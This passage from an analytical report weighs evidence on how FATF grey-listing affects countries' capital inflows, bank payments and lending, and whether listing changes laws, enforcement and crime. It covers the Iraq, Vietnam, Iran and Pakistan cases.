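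This difference makes an ordinary recession a less likely explanation, because people and firms buy less from abroad in a recession, so outgoing payments would fall too. A slump in exports could reduce incoming payments alone, but Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence that listing affected trade.

They also found that payments were more likely to fall if they came from countries whose own controls on money laundering were weak. This fits poorly with the market-enforcement theory, because if banks were reacting to the threat of fines, those in New York and Frankfurt should have cut back the most. One possible explanation is that banks in weakly regulated countries feared their own correspondent banks would question payments to a listed country.

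A count of payments is also a poor measure of their total value. If thousands of migrants stop sending $200 each while an oil company keeps sending $50 million, the count falls sharply but the total hardly changes. The count still matters because the migrants' families lose money they depend on, but it does not measure the loss to the whole economy.

Payments can also become more expensive without becoming fewer, and the main listing studies do not measure prices. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper on money-laundering risk in general, found that this risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. A study of fees might therefore find harm from listing that a study of the number of payments would miss.

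### Lending between banks

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* contains the best-known estimate. Morse used quarterly data for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly the amount a country's banks owe to banks abroad. These liabilities were about 14 percent lower when a country was on the list. By comparison, the median country's liabilities fell by about 10 percent between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis.

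That estimate is based on only 656 observations, each covering one country in one quarter. In 2024 Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis and found that the number was small because Morse's regression dropped every observation that was missing any control variable. This left only ten of the 47 listed countries.

Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the control variables but kept the same 656 observations, and the estimate hardly changed. Without those variables, they could then add back the countries that Morse's regression had dropped. When they did, the effect almost disappeared. In the table, a coefficient of −0.157 means a fall of about 14 percent, and the standard error shows how uncertain the estimate is.

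| Version of the regression | Observations | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's sample and control variables | 656 | −0.157 | 0.045 |
| Same sample, no control variables | 656 | −0.148 | 0.046 |
| All countries with lending data, no control variables | 2,680 | −0.029 | 0.019 |
| Control variables restored, with gaps filled by estimates | 2,500 | +0.047 | 0.031 |

With the usual margin of error, the estimate of −0.029 is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. The larger sample is therefore strong evidence against a 14 percent fall in the average listed country, but not against a small fall.

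Morse could reply that the theory applies only to countries that compete for foreign capital. Cuba and Syria, which had little to lose, were among the countries with the most missing data, so adding such countries may hide a real effect in others. This defence is reasonable, and Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that listing may hurt some countries. But Morse's ten countries were in the sample because they published complete statistics, not because they depended on foreign banks. A fair test would choose countries by their dependence on foreign banks before looking at the results.

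Case-Ruchala and Nance also objected to the method. Countries join the list at different times, so a standard regression partly compares newly listed countries with ones listed earlier. That comparison is misleading if lending to the earlier group is still changing because of its own listing. They therefore applied a newer method to data from 2000 to 2020, comparing each group of newly listed countries with countries that the FATF never listed.

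That method gave an estimate of about −0.10, with a range from −0.43 to +0.23, or roughly a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. Morse's original figure is well inside this range. Many of the groups contained only a few countries, and the method had to treat a country as listed even after it left the list. The result is too imprecise to show that listing has no effect on lending, so most of the evidence comes from the simpler comparison of 656 and 2,680 observations.

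### Capital inflows around the time of listing

Capital inflows are the money that foreigners put into a country, for example by buying shares, making loans or building factories, minus what they take out. Inflows can fall even when foreigners are still adding money overall, as when they invest a net $2 billion in a quarter instead of the usual $2.5 billion.

Many things affect capital inflows, and a researcher who picks control variables by hand may end up with the ones that produce a striking result. Kida and Paetzold instead used lasso, a statistical procedure, to choose among 2,842 candidates, including American interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. Lasso penalises complexity, so variables that contribute little drop out. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted inflows and again to find those that best predicted listing, then put both sets into an ordinary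 regression. This should adjust for something like a falling credit rating, which could both deter investors and precede a listing. It cannot adjust for factors missing from the data, such as a corruption scandal.

Kida and Paetzold used data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been listed. Capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP from three quarters before listing to three quarters after. Foreign direct investment (lasting stakes in businesses such as factories) was lower by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment in shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other inflows, mainly loans and trade credit, by 3.6 percent. The parts add up to more than the total because Kida and Paetzold estimated each one separately.

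A fall of 7.6 percent is hard to believe when banks are asked only to take the list's findings into account. Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate also rises with the period studied, from 4.8 percent with one quarter on either side of the listing to 8.2 percent with four. Yet a chart in the same paper shows inflows dropping sharply at listing and then recovering. If the drop was brief, averaging over a longer period should make it look smaller. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that other events may explain the larger figures.

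Inflows to banks fell by 2.0 percent of quarterly GDP, less than other private lending (2.4 percent) or foreign direct investment. This also does not fit market enforcement, because bank lending should have fallen most if banks' compliance departments caused the drop. A general loss of confidence in a troubled country would explain the pattern better.

Kida and Paetzold also count the first blacklist, from 2000 to 2006, as grey-listing, so their average is a weaker guide to the effect of the present grey list. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations. To test whether this affected the estimate, they added artificial observations that resembled the real ones, and the estimate stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 percent. But artificial observations provide no evidence about countries that the FATF never listed.

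Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), used the same lasso method and found a much smaller effect. They say their data cover 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, from 2000 to 2024. They estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. Using interbank messages from 2010 to 2017, they also estimated that the value of payments arriving through banks fell by 2.1 percent.

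A second machine-learning technique gave similar results, 2.3 percent for capital inflows and 1.8 percent for bank payments. It uses many decision trees to predict both a country's inflows and whether it will be near a listing. It then checks whether inflows were lower than predicted when the model had not predicted the listing. This technique allows for more complicated relationships than lasso, but it depends on the same control variables.

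The IDB estimates have a problem similar to the one in Morse's study. With no control variables, the estimated fall in capital inflows was 0.4 percent and not statistically significant, based on 12,846 observations. As Lagarda and Verastegui added controls, the estimate grew to 2.6 percent, but missing data cut the sample to 847 observations. The larger estimate could come from better adjustment or from the countries that remained in the sample. Lagarda and Verastegui could have checked by running the regression without controls on those 847 observations, as Case-Ruchala and Nance did with Morse's sample.

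Using a second technique, Lagarda and Verastegui find a 2.3 percent fall across all 12,846 observations. But this technique also relied on credit ratings, and adding those to the lasso regression had reduced the sample to 2,216. They do not explain how the second technique dealt with the missing ratings.

The data also appear to contain errors. The paper reports 12,846 observations, but 86 countries over 100 quarters could supply at most 8,600, so the sample must differ from the one it describes. The paper's list of grey-listed countries, which Lagarda and Verastegui call complete, omits Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates, both of which were grey-listed during the period. If the data include these two countries, the regressions wrongly treated them as unlisted. Two countries may not change the average much, but such mistakes make the precise figures less reliable.

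### The change when the FATF publishes the list

Lagarda and Verastegui also tried to separate the effect of publication from earlier changes. For each listed country, they fitted one trend line to about a year of quarterly data before listing and another to about a year from listing onwards. Their estimate is the gap between the two lines at the time of listing, which measures the effect of listing if nothing else changed abruptly then.

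When countries were listed, capital inflows dropped by 1.4 percent of quarterly GDP and bank payments by 1.3 percent. To check whether FATF meetings tended to coincide with bad news, a placebo test moved each country's listing to other quarters in which the FATF published its lists, 500 times. The false dates produced almost no drop on average. This makes a seasonal pattern or a recurring global event an unlikely explanation, but a national crisis in the same quarter as the real listing could still distort the result.

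The estimate for bank payments rests on only 14 or 15 listings, so one or two unusual countries could change it a lot. It also varied from about 0.5 to 2.0 percent depending on the control variables. The estimate for capital inflows is firmer because it rests on 34 to 39 listings. But its data are quarterly, so they capture the effect of a listing on a single day only roughly. When the FATF lists a country in June, most of that quarter's money has already arrived.

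This drop is smaller than the average fall from the lasso method, even though that average includes quarters before the listing. Inflows may have kept falling afterwards. They may also have been unusually low long before the FATF acted. If so, part of the average reflects the country's existing problems, and the smaller figure better measures the effect of listing.

When countries left the list, inflows recovered 40 to 70 percent of the original drop. Lagarda and Verastegui think the recovery is incomplete because banks need time to rebuild correspondent relationships. That is plausible, but their figures do not establish that the recovery was incomplete. For bank payments, the margin of error includes both no recovery and a complete one. Capital inflows did rise, but their margin of error also includes a complete recovery. The method covers only about a year after removal, so it cannot show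 whether the rest of the money returned later.

The effect was larger in emerging and developing economies, where capital inflows dropped by 1.6 percent when a country was listed. The drop in advanced economies was 0.9 percent and not statistically significant. Countries more open to trade and foreign capital also lost more. This supports Morse's view that listing matters most to countries that depend on foreign money, and it may help explain why the effect shrank when Case-Ruchala and Nance added countries with fewer financial links.

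### The losses in dollars

The IMF and IDB estimates are shares of quarterly GDP. An economy that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so the IMF's 7.6 percent would be a loss of about $1.9 billion a quarter. Treating it as a share of annual GDP would give $7.6 billion, four times too much.

| Estimate | Share of quarterly GDP | Loss per quarter | Loss if it lasted a full year |
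|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, all capital inflows | 7.55% | $1.89 billion | $7.6 billion |
| IMF, foreign direct investment | 3.03% | $760 million | $3.0 billion |
| IMF, portfolio investment | 2.93% | $730 million | $2.9 billion |
| IMF, other inflows | 3.55% | $890 million | $3.6 billion |
| IDB, capital inflows, average around listing | 2.57% | $640 million | $2.6 billion |
| IDB, bank payments, average around listing | 2.11% | $530 million | $2.1 billion |
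| IDB, capital inflows, drop at publication | 1.43% | $360 million | $1.4 billion |
| IDB, bank payments, drop at publication | 1.25% | $310 million | $1.3 billion |

Adding the IDB figures for capital inflows and bank payments could count some money twice, because a foreign investor's bank transfer can appear in both. The last column assumes the loss continues unchanged for four quarters, which neither paper shows. Capital inflows would recover by about $210 million a quarter when the country left the list, according to the IDB estimates.

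These sums are not losses of GDP. A country that receives $360 million less from abroad in a quarter may borrow more at home, use its reserves or import less, and the damage to output depends on how well it can make these adjustments.

Lagarda and Verastegui also publish annual figures, which look much smaller. The average fall around listing is 0.5 to 0.8 percent of annual GDP, or $500 million to $800 million for this economy. But these figures spread the loss over every year in the data for countries that were ever listed, including years when those countries were off the list. The table's last column is a better guide for a government that expects to spend a whole year on the list and has reason to think the loss would last.

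### Investment, aid and money going out

The evidence of harm is weaker for long-term investment than for payments. Foreign direct investment amounts to a few percent of GDP in most developing countries, so a fall as large as the IMF's estimate of 3.0 percent of GDP would wipe out much of it. Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant effect on foreign direct investment in any version of their analysis. Kida and Paetzold cite a study by Farias and de Almeida of 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, seven of them listed. That study found a fall of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP, roughly a tenth of the IMF figure.

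The reforms that follow an evaluation may attract investors. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny compared countries that the FATF evaluated at different times. They found that stronger rules raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent but reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent, mainly in goods that launderers can easily use to move money. They did not study listing, but if reforms have these effects, a listed country that is also reforming may gain investment from the reforms while losing it from the listing. A comparison of total investment before and after listing would then show only the net change.

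The result for aid depends on how researchers handle missing data. When Case-Ruchala and Nance filled the gaps with estimates, they found that listed countries received less World Bank assistance, which agrees with the earlier finding by De Koker and two colleagues. The effect disappeared when they left the gaps unfilled, and also when they used the newer method.

The studies also disagree on whether listing makes residents send money abroad. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows surged a few quarters before listing, then fell by about 3 percent of quarterly GDP at listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital outflows rose by 1.8 percent around the time of listing, with a jump of 1.2 percent at publication. For bank outflows at publication, they report a rise of about 0.6 percent in the main text but a fall of about 0.7 percent in the detailed tables, neither statistically significant.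 Case-Ruchala and Nance found lower outflows of portfolio investment in their simpler regressions and no clear change with the newer method. This evidence is too mixed to conclude that listing causes capital flight.

### Which disagreements are real

Some of the findings are compatible. Incoming payments can fall without much change in what a country's banks owe abroad, because existing loans may run for years. Suppose the banks in the $100 billion economy owe $10 billion abroad and new lending falls by $100 million a quarter. After a year, the debt is $400 million, or 4 percent, lower than it would have been. That is a real loss, but it is within the margin of error of Case-Ruchala and Nance's larger sample, so they could easily have missed it.

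The IMF's estimate for inflows to banks is harder to reconcile with the larger sample. The estimated loss is about $490 million a quarter, which would reduce the same debt by almost 20 percent in a year. If the average listed country lost that much, the loss should have appeared in the larger sample.

The IMF and IDB papers also conflict. They measure the same kind of money with nearly the same method, yet the IMF estimate is about three times the IDB estimate, and their margins of error do not overlap. The IDB sample includes more rich countries, but that cannot be the main reason, since the IDB paper's second technique gave a fall of only 2.5 percent for emerging and developing economies alone. Other possible reasons are that the papers cover different periods and that Lagarda and Verastegui adjusted for changes common to all countries quarter by quarter, while Kida and Paetzold did so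 year by year. Lagarda and Verastegui build on the IMF paper but do not explain why their result is so much smaller.

The IDB's smaller figures are easier to reconcile with the other studies and are the better guide for a developing economy with many foreign ties. Even so, a finance minister should treat a loss of 1 or 2 percent of quarterly GDP as a possibility rather than a forecast.

### Data that could settle it

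The easiest step would be to run all the methods on the same countries and listing dates. Researchers could then see how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the samples.

A better comparison group would help more. Some countries fail their evaluations but stay off the grey list because their financial sectors are too small for the FATF to prioritize. Countries just above and just below the size threshold may have similarly weak laws, but only the larger ones are likely to be listed. If access to money fell only in the listed countries, weak laws could not be the whole explanation. There may be too few countries near the threshold for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would address the main objection to the existing studies.

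Researchers could run another test using the European Union's separate list. The FATF added Monaco to its grey list in June 2024, but the EU did not list it until August 2025, and EU banks had to make enhanced checks only after the EU listing. Researchers could compare payments to Monaco from EU banks with payments from banks elsewhere. If both fell after June 2024, that would suggest that banks respond to the FATF's judgement, whereas a fall only in payments from EU banks, and only after August 2025, would suggest that they respond to legal duties.

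Both tests need better records than researchers have had. SWIFT's monthly data would be more useful if they included the value of each payment and ran from before a country's evaluation until well after its removal from the list. Large banks could supply records of when they closed correspondent accounts, what fees they charged and how long they held payments for checks. Unlike national totals, these records would show whether a listing delayed or stopped particular payments.

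## Does listing change laws and reduce crime?

Listing gets laws passed and probably makes governments enforce them somewhat more. Nobody has shown that it reduces crime. A parliament can make terrorist financing a crime in a few weeks, but prosecutors may need years to win a case, and criminals can respond by moving their money another way.

### Laws passed

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse tested whether listing leads countries to criminalize terrorist financing. She used a duration model, which estimates how likely each country without such a law is to pass one in the next period. Listing significantly increased the number of countries with these laws. This finding doesn't depend on Morse's disputed estimate of lost bank lending, because a government that wrongly feared losing money would have had the same reason to pass a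 law.

The comparison between listed and unlisted countries could mislead in either direction. Grey-listed governments have promised to reform, and some might have acted without the listing. Other governments pass laws in the year before a possible listing, which makes unlisted countries look better and hides part of the effect. Kuwait did most of its work in that period. When the FATF listed it in February 2026, the FATF said Kuwait had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the actions its evaluators had recommended, and the action plan had only three items.

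The FATF's own evidence that listing works is the number of countries that have completed their plans. SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, where Madagascar's financial intelligence unit reproduces FATF text, reports that as of October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112. Of those 112, 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The FATF concludes that listing "has proved effective".

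That is a completion rate of 76 percent, but it is a poor measure of how well listing works, because every country that leaves counts as a success. The other 27 were just the countries on the two lists that month. If the FATF stopped adding countries, the rate could eventually approach 100 percent even if each country took 15 years to leave.

Countries that return to the list are more informative. At least ten of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list after October 2026 had left it before: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam. Some may have let their reforms lapse, while others may have kept them but failed a harder test. Most of the earlier listings were based on evaluations that mainly examined a country's laws, whereas evaluators now rate results separately.

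Uganda, which left the list in 2017 and returned in 2020, shows that a government can pass many laws without meeting the standard. According to Maslen, it amended its money-laundering law, amended its anti-terrorism law three times, issued regulations under both and set up a financial intelligence authority. Yet the evaluation that Maslen links to its return rated it non-compliant on 21 of the 40 Recommendations.

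### Laws enforced

Evaluators consistently rate countries' laws higher than their results. In 2022 the FATF reviewed the ratings from its previous round of evaluations and put satisfactory technical compliance at 76 percent, up from 36 percent in 2012. The gap between law and practice was especially wide for company ownership. 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to find out who really owned a company, but only 9 percent did so effectively.

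The rise from 36 to 76 percent can't be credited to listing alone. Over the same decade, the IMF, the World Bank and the regional bodies helped many countries draft laws, and countries that were never close to being listed also improved.

The new round of evaluations can't yet show whether the gap is closing. The seven reports the FATF had adopted by June 2026 all cover its own members, most of them rich, so their ratings would be a poor guide to the wider network. Türkiye's report is the most relevant to listing because Türkiye is the only one of the seven members to have been on the present grey list, most recently from October 2021 to June 2024. The FATF planned to publish the report in September or October 2026. Higher effectiveness ratings than in Türkiye's 2019 evaluation would suggest that reforms made under the listing had lasted, though the change in method makes the ratings hard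 to compare.

In its action plans, the FATF now asks countries to enforce laws as well as pass them. In June 2026 it told Angola, Bolivia, Kenya, Kuwait and Laos, among others, to increase their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. Côte d'Ivoire had already done so, and the FATF credited it with a sustained increase in money-laundering and terrorist-financing cases before removing it from the list that October. This increase is better evidence of listing's effect than a new statute would be, because police and prosecutors had to change what they did.

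A count of prosecutions can still mislead. Suppose a country prosecutes ten money-laundering cases a year and its action plan calls for more. Prosecutors could spend two years investigating a minister's offshore companies, or they could add a laundering charge to 30 ordinary drug cases. The second choice would quadruple the total without any investigation of the minister. The FATF tries to prevent this by asking for cases "in line with risks", and it requires Bolivia to look beyond corruption and drug trafficking. The FATF's visitors then have to judge whether the new cases match the country's risks.

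Some reforms reach private firms too. Mauritius was rated non-compliant on 13 Recommendations in its 2018 evaluation and went on the grey list in 2020. According to Maslen, its regulators then penalised firms that broke the rules, and the government set up a compulsory register of company owners. The accountants' professional body published guidance and encouraged its members to report suspicious transactions more often and in more detail. The FATF removed Mauritius from the list after a visit in 2021.

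Other governments lack the means to do this. Maslen says Senegal struggled with its plan partly because it was short of money to train staff and because cash was widely used. Haiti has missed every deadline since making its commitment in June 2021, although the FATF accepts that its government is trying during a security crisis. A threat can lead officials to give financial crime a higher priority, but it can't supply trained investigators or give the police control of a port.

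### Experiments with suspicious customers

Evaluators announce their visits, so firms have time to prepare. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested how firms treat customers when no inspector is watching. They posed as business consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would stay confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

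FATF rules require countries to make such firms establish who the real owner is, normally from certified identity documents. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Many firms never answered. They may have been refusing a suspicious customer or may just have been busy, so these percentages describe only the firms that replied.

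The researchers also varied the emails at random, which let them test what changes a firm's behaviour. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions had the following results:

- Mentioning the FATF and its rules made no detectable difference to compliance.
- Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made firms less likely to follow the rules.
- A customer whose nationality and work suggested terrorist financing received fewer offers of an anonymous company, but also fewer replies that met the standard.
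- Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced such offers from American firms.

The first and last results suggest that firms worry more about an agency that can investigate them than about an international rule. This fits how listing is supposed to work, since the FATF pressures a government, which must then pressure firms. If the government passes the law without enforcing it, a salesperson answering emails may notice no change.

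Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The FATF had blacklisted several havens in 2000, including the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, and the OECD had run its own campaign against them, so this is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can change behaviour. But although Findley and colleagues assigned the emails at random, countries were not listed at random, so other factors could explain the difference. For example, many havens license the firms that set up companies, perhaps partly to protect an industry their economies depend on.

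In *Banking Bad?*, the three later ran a similar test on banks. They asked banks around the world about opening accounts for companies the researchers had set up, and varied how risky the companies looked. Banks following the FATF's risk-based approach should have been much warier of the riskier companies, but the banks' replies depended surprisingly little on the risk.

A bank that sends a friendly reply to an email may still reject the application once it sees the documents. The bank experiment is therefore weaker evidence of actual laundering than the company experiment, in which some firms offered the anonymous company outright. It still raises a problem for Morse's theory, because if banks pay little attention to risk in a customer's first enquiry, a country's listing may not affect that stage much either.

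### How much criminal money governments seize

The best-known estimates suggest that criminals keep nearly all of their money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put global criminal proceeds in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 percent of global GDP. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money moving through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU governments provisionally seized 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent.

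Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, used such figures in a 2020 article to argue that anti-money-laundering policy might be the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs firms more than a hundred times what governments recover.

The seizure rate is uncertain because nobody knows how much criminals earn. The UN's estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.5 percent of global GDP and relied on old surveys and on extrapolation from a few countries. But even if criminals earned only a tenth of what the UN thought, the seizure rate would still be just 2 percent, up from 0.2 percent.

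A bigger problem is that seizures are only one aim of the rules. A drug dealer who spends his income on rent and food leaves little to seize, however good the police are. A bank that turns away a launderer may prevent a crime without any money being seized. Bank records can also help convict a kidnapper who has no assets. In a 2009 study, the economist Joras Ferwerda found that countries with stronger anti-money-laundering policies tended to have less crime, especially if they cooperated well with other countries. But well-run countries may have both stronger policies and less crime, so the correlation does not prove that the policies reduced crime.

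None of these estimates measures the effect of listing, because they combine listed and unlisted countries. To measure it, researchers would have to compare seizures, laundering prices or crime rates in listed countries with those in similar unlisted countries. The FATF checks only the action plan when deciding whether to remove a country, so a country can leave the list while its crime rate rises.

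### Iraq and Vietnam on the list again

Iraq was on the grey list from October 2013 to June 2018. Its action plan called for adequate laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and Iraq passed a new law against both in 2015, while the Islamic State group controlled part of the country. The FATF listed Iraq again in June 2026, and the new nine-point plan includes correcting technical faults in the terrorist-financing offence.

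Iraq's return to the list does not prove that its first reforms failed, because the FATF has widened what the terrorist-financing offence must cover since 2013, such as paying for foreign fighters' travel. But most of the new plan concerns problems that a law alone could not have fixed. Iraq has to detect informal money-transfer businesses, obtain better reports of suspicious transactions, pursue more money-laundering cases and review the sentences its courts impose. A study that checked only whether Iraq had passed a law would have counted it as a success in 2015.

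Vietnam left the grey list in 2014 and returned in June 2023. 品傳媒 reports that the deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's current plan had passed by May 2025. In October 2026, the FATF expressed "significant concern" about the country's pace, according to Finanssivalvonta. The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026) described this as putting Vietnam on notice.

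Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 a deputy prime minister signed a decision issuing a new national action plan for meeting Vietnam's commitments. The FATF's warning came four months later. The delay could reflect weak agencies as easily as unwillingness, but more than three years on the grey list had not been enough to get the plan finished. If the FATF carries out its threat and Vietnam then moves quickly, that would suggest that fear of the black list is much stronger than the discomfort of being on the grey one.

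### Iran's reservations

Iran has adopted some of the legal text the FATF demanded while openly rejecting part of its meaning. The FATF and Iran agreed on an action plan in 2016, and countermeasures have applied since February 2020. Two of the main demands were that Iran ratify the UN conventions against organised crime (the Palermo Convention) and terrorist financing. Iran International's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* reports that the Expediency Council, which settles disputes between Iran's parliament and its clerical overseers, conditionally approved joining the Palermo Convention in May 2025.

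In January 2026 Iran told the FATF that it had ratified both conventions. It had attached reservations, which are statements that a country rejects parts of a treaty or will apply them only in its own way. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) called several of them "overly broad" and said that Iran had still not done most of its 2016 plan. In September Iran reported that it had developed a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. Finanssivalvonta's summary of the October Plenary calls this limited progress and says that Iran must rule out any exceptions to its terrorist-financing offence.

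In earlier statements, the FATF objected that Iran's terrorist financing law exempted groups fighting foreign occupation, colonialism and racism. Iran supports armed groups that it describes in those terms and that the United States and others call terrorists. Such an exemption would let Iran make terrorist financing a crime and still fund those groups legally. Technical help with drafting would not resolve the disagreement over which groups are terrorists.

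Listing has still affected Iranian politics. According to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*, President Masoud Pezeshkian has repeatedly argued for cooperation because the financial restrictions hurt the economy. Hardliners oppose concessions. Ratification, even with reservations, was a real change after years of deadlock. It is hard to say how much of this came from the FATF, since Iran was also under American sanctions and, by October 2026, a naval blockade.

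The pressure has been less successful at stopping the trade it is meant to restrict. Rudaw cites a Reuters investigation that found at least $2 billion worth of military equipment had entered Iran since January 2025. Of the transactions Reuters reviewed, 97 percent were settled "without currency transfer", and bank compliance checks do little to deter buyers who pay without moving money through a bank.

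### A norm or only its legal text?

The lists have spread the legal text of the FATF's rules much further than the norm, which is the belief that people ought to follow those rules even when breaking them would be easy and profitable. Many governments now have similar offences, financial intelligence units and reporting duties, but their firms and officials often apply them weakly. Iran's reservations are unusual mainly because they put its disagreement in writing. A government that agrees with every Recommendation but never prosecutes anyone powerful may be just as far from accepting the norm, and is much harder to challenge.

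Laws passed only to satisfy the FATF can still be useful, because police can't investigate terrorist financing if it isn't a crime, and a later, reforming government can use them. The prosecutions in Côte d'Ivoire and the penalties in Mauritius show that some countries did more than pass laws while the FATF was monitoring them. To find out whether they continue, researchers could send firms the kind of emails that Findley and colleagues used, before a country is listed, while it is listed and two years after it is removed. If firms asked for identification more often only while the country was listed, the listing would have changed their behaviour but not their view of what they ought to do.

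## Pakistan on the grey list, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan spent 52 months on the grey list, from June 2018 to October 2022. Evaluators documented in detail the serious weaknesses in its controls on terrorist financing, but politics also mattered. The United States chose when to press for the listing, India wanted it to last, and China and other countries friendly to Pakistan helped keep the country off the black list.

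Most of the dispute concerned two armed groups that fight Indian rule in Kashmir. Lashkar-e-Taiba carried out the 2008 attack on Mumbai, which killed 166 people. Its founder, Hafiz Saeed, also ran Jamaat-ud-Dawa, an Islamic charity with schools, clinics and ambulances. Jaish-e-Mohammed, led by Masood Azhar, claimed the bombing at Pulwama in February 2019, which killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. Both groups are on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, so every country must freeze their assets. India accuses Pakistan's army and intelligence services of supporting the groups, which Pakistan denies.

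### Earlier listings

Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington, described the FATF's earlier actions on Pakistan in a 2020 article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In 2008 the FATF identified Pakistan as a high risk for money laundering, then relented after a series of technical measures. It put the country on the grey list in 2012 and took it off in 2015, after Pakistan changed its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing.

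Haqqani thinks Pakistani officials tend to work through a checklist until the pressure eases, without permanently closing the groups they favour. In the 1990s, for example, Pakistan banned Harkat-ul-Ansar after it kidnapped an American tourist, and the group reappeared as Harkat-ul-Mujahideen. Haqqani, a long-standing critic of Pakistan's army, predicted in the same article that Pakistan would leave the list "after a decent interval and a spate of superficial measures".

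### The nomination of February 2018

The 2018 listing began with a nomination by other governments, not with a mutual evaluation. Relations between Pakistan and the United States were very bad at the time. In January 2018 President Donald Trump accused Pakistan of sheltering militants who were fighting American troops in Afghanistan, and his administration suspended security aid. The next month, American diplomats asked the FATF to review Pakistan.

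*Pakistan's FATF Woes* (Chowdhury, 2020) attributes the listing to the United States, with support from Britain, France and Germany. Chowdhury, a former foreign minister of Bangladesh, had no obvious stake in the outcome. *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF* (Nanjappa, 2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, gives India some of the credit.

Pakistan tried to block the nomination. Days before the Plenary, its president issued a decree that extended the national ban on terrorist organisations to every group on the UN list, including Jamaat-ud-Dawa. At first Pakistan also had enough support from other members. Reuters reported that China, Turkey and the Gulf Co-operation Council, whose largest member is Saudi Arabia, opposed the motion, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced that there was no consensus against his country.

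The Americans then asked for a second discussion at the same Plenary. By its end, the Gulf council and China had dropped their objections, according to Reuters, and Turkey did not keep objecting alone. China won the FATF's vice-presidency at about the same time, and Saudi Arabia became a full member in 2019. These events led to talk of a bargain, but their timing alone doesn't prove there was one.

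The FATF gave Pakistan until June to agree on an action plan. Pakistan sent its written commitment on 22 June, and its delegates met FATF members one by one to ask for support, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2018). The FATF published the listing on 29 June.

### The 27 items

The action plan had 27 items, which FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) summarises under ten headings. Nearly all of them begin with the word "demonstrating", so new laws alone would not satisfy them. Pakistan had to show that:

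- banks and their supervisors understood the risk of terrorist financing, and that penalties made banks follow the rules
- the authorities were acting against illegal money-transfer businesses and people carrying cash across the border
- police and prosecutors were pursuing people and groups on the UN list, and courts were imposing deterrent sentences
- the state was freezing the groups' money and property, and denying them the use of buildings and services they controlled

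The last of these targeted organisations like Jamaat-ud-Dawa. A clinic can treat patients and still collect donations for an armed group, so the government had to take over clinics as well as freeze bank accounts.

Pakistan's progress was slow at first. The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted an early statement in which the FATF found that Pakistan had revised its assessment of terrorist-financing risks but did "not demonstrate a proper understanding" of them. The table shows the counts that the FATF announced after its meetings.

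| Plenary | Items met in the 2018 plan (of 27) | Items met in the 2021 plan (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 | |
| February 2020 | 14 | |
| October 2020 | 21 | |
| February 2021 | 24 | |
| June 2021 | 26 | Plan adopted |
| October 2021 | 26 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 26 | 6 |
| June 2022 | 27 | 7 |

Pakistan's most dangerous moment came in February 2020, when all the plan's deadlines had passed and barely half the items were complete. The FATF gave Pakistan four more months and threatened to ask governments to tell their banks to give "special attention" to business with it. The FATF then postponed the June decision to October because of the pandemic.

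### The regional evaluation of 2019

While Pakistan was working on the plan, its regional body, the Asia/Pacific Group, evaluated the country's whole system for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. According to the FATF's *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), the assessors visited in October 2018, four months after the listing, and the FATF reviewed and endorsed their findings.

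The assessors rated Pakistan compliant with one of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with nine, partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. For effectiveness, they gave it ten low ratings and one moderate rating out of 11. Both sets of ratings were far worse than the thresholds that now send a country to review.

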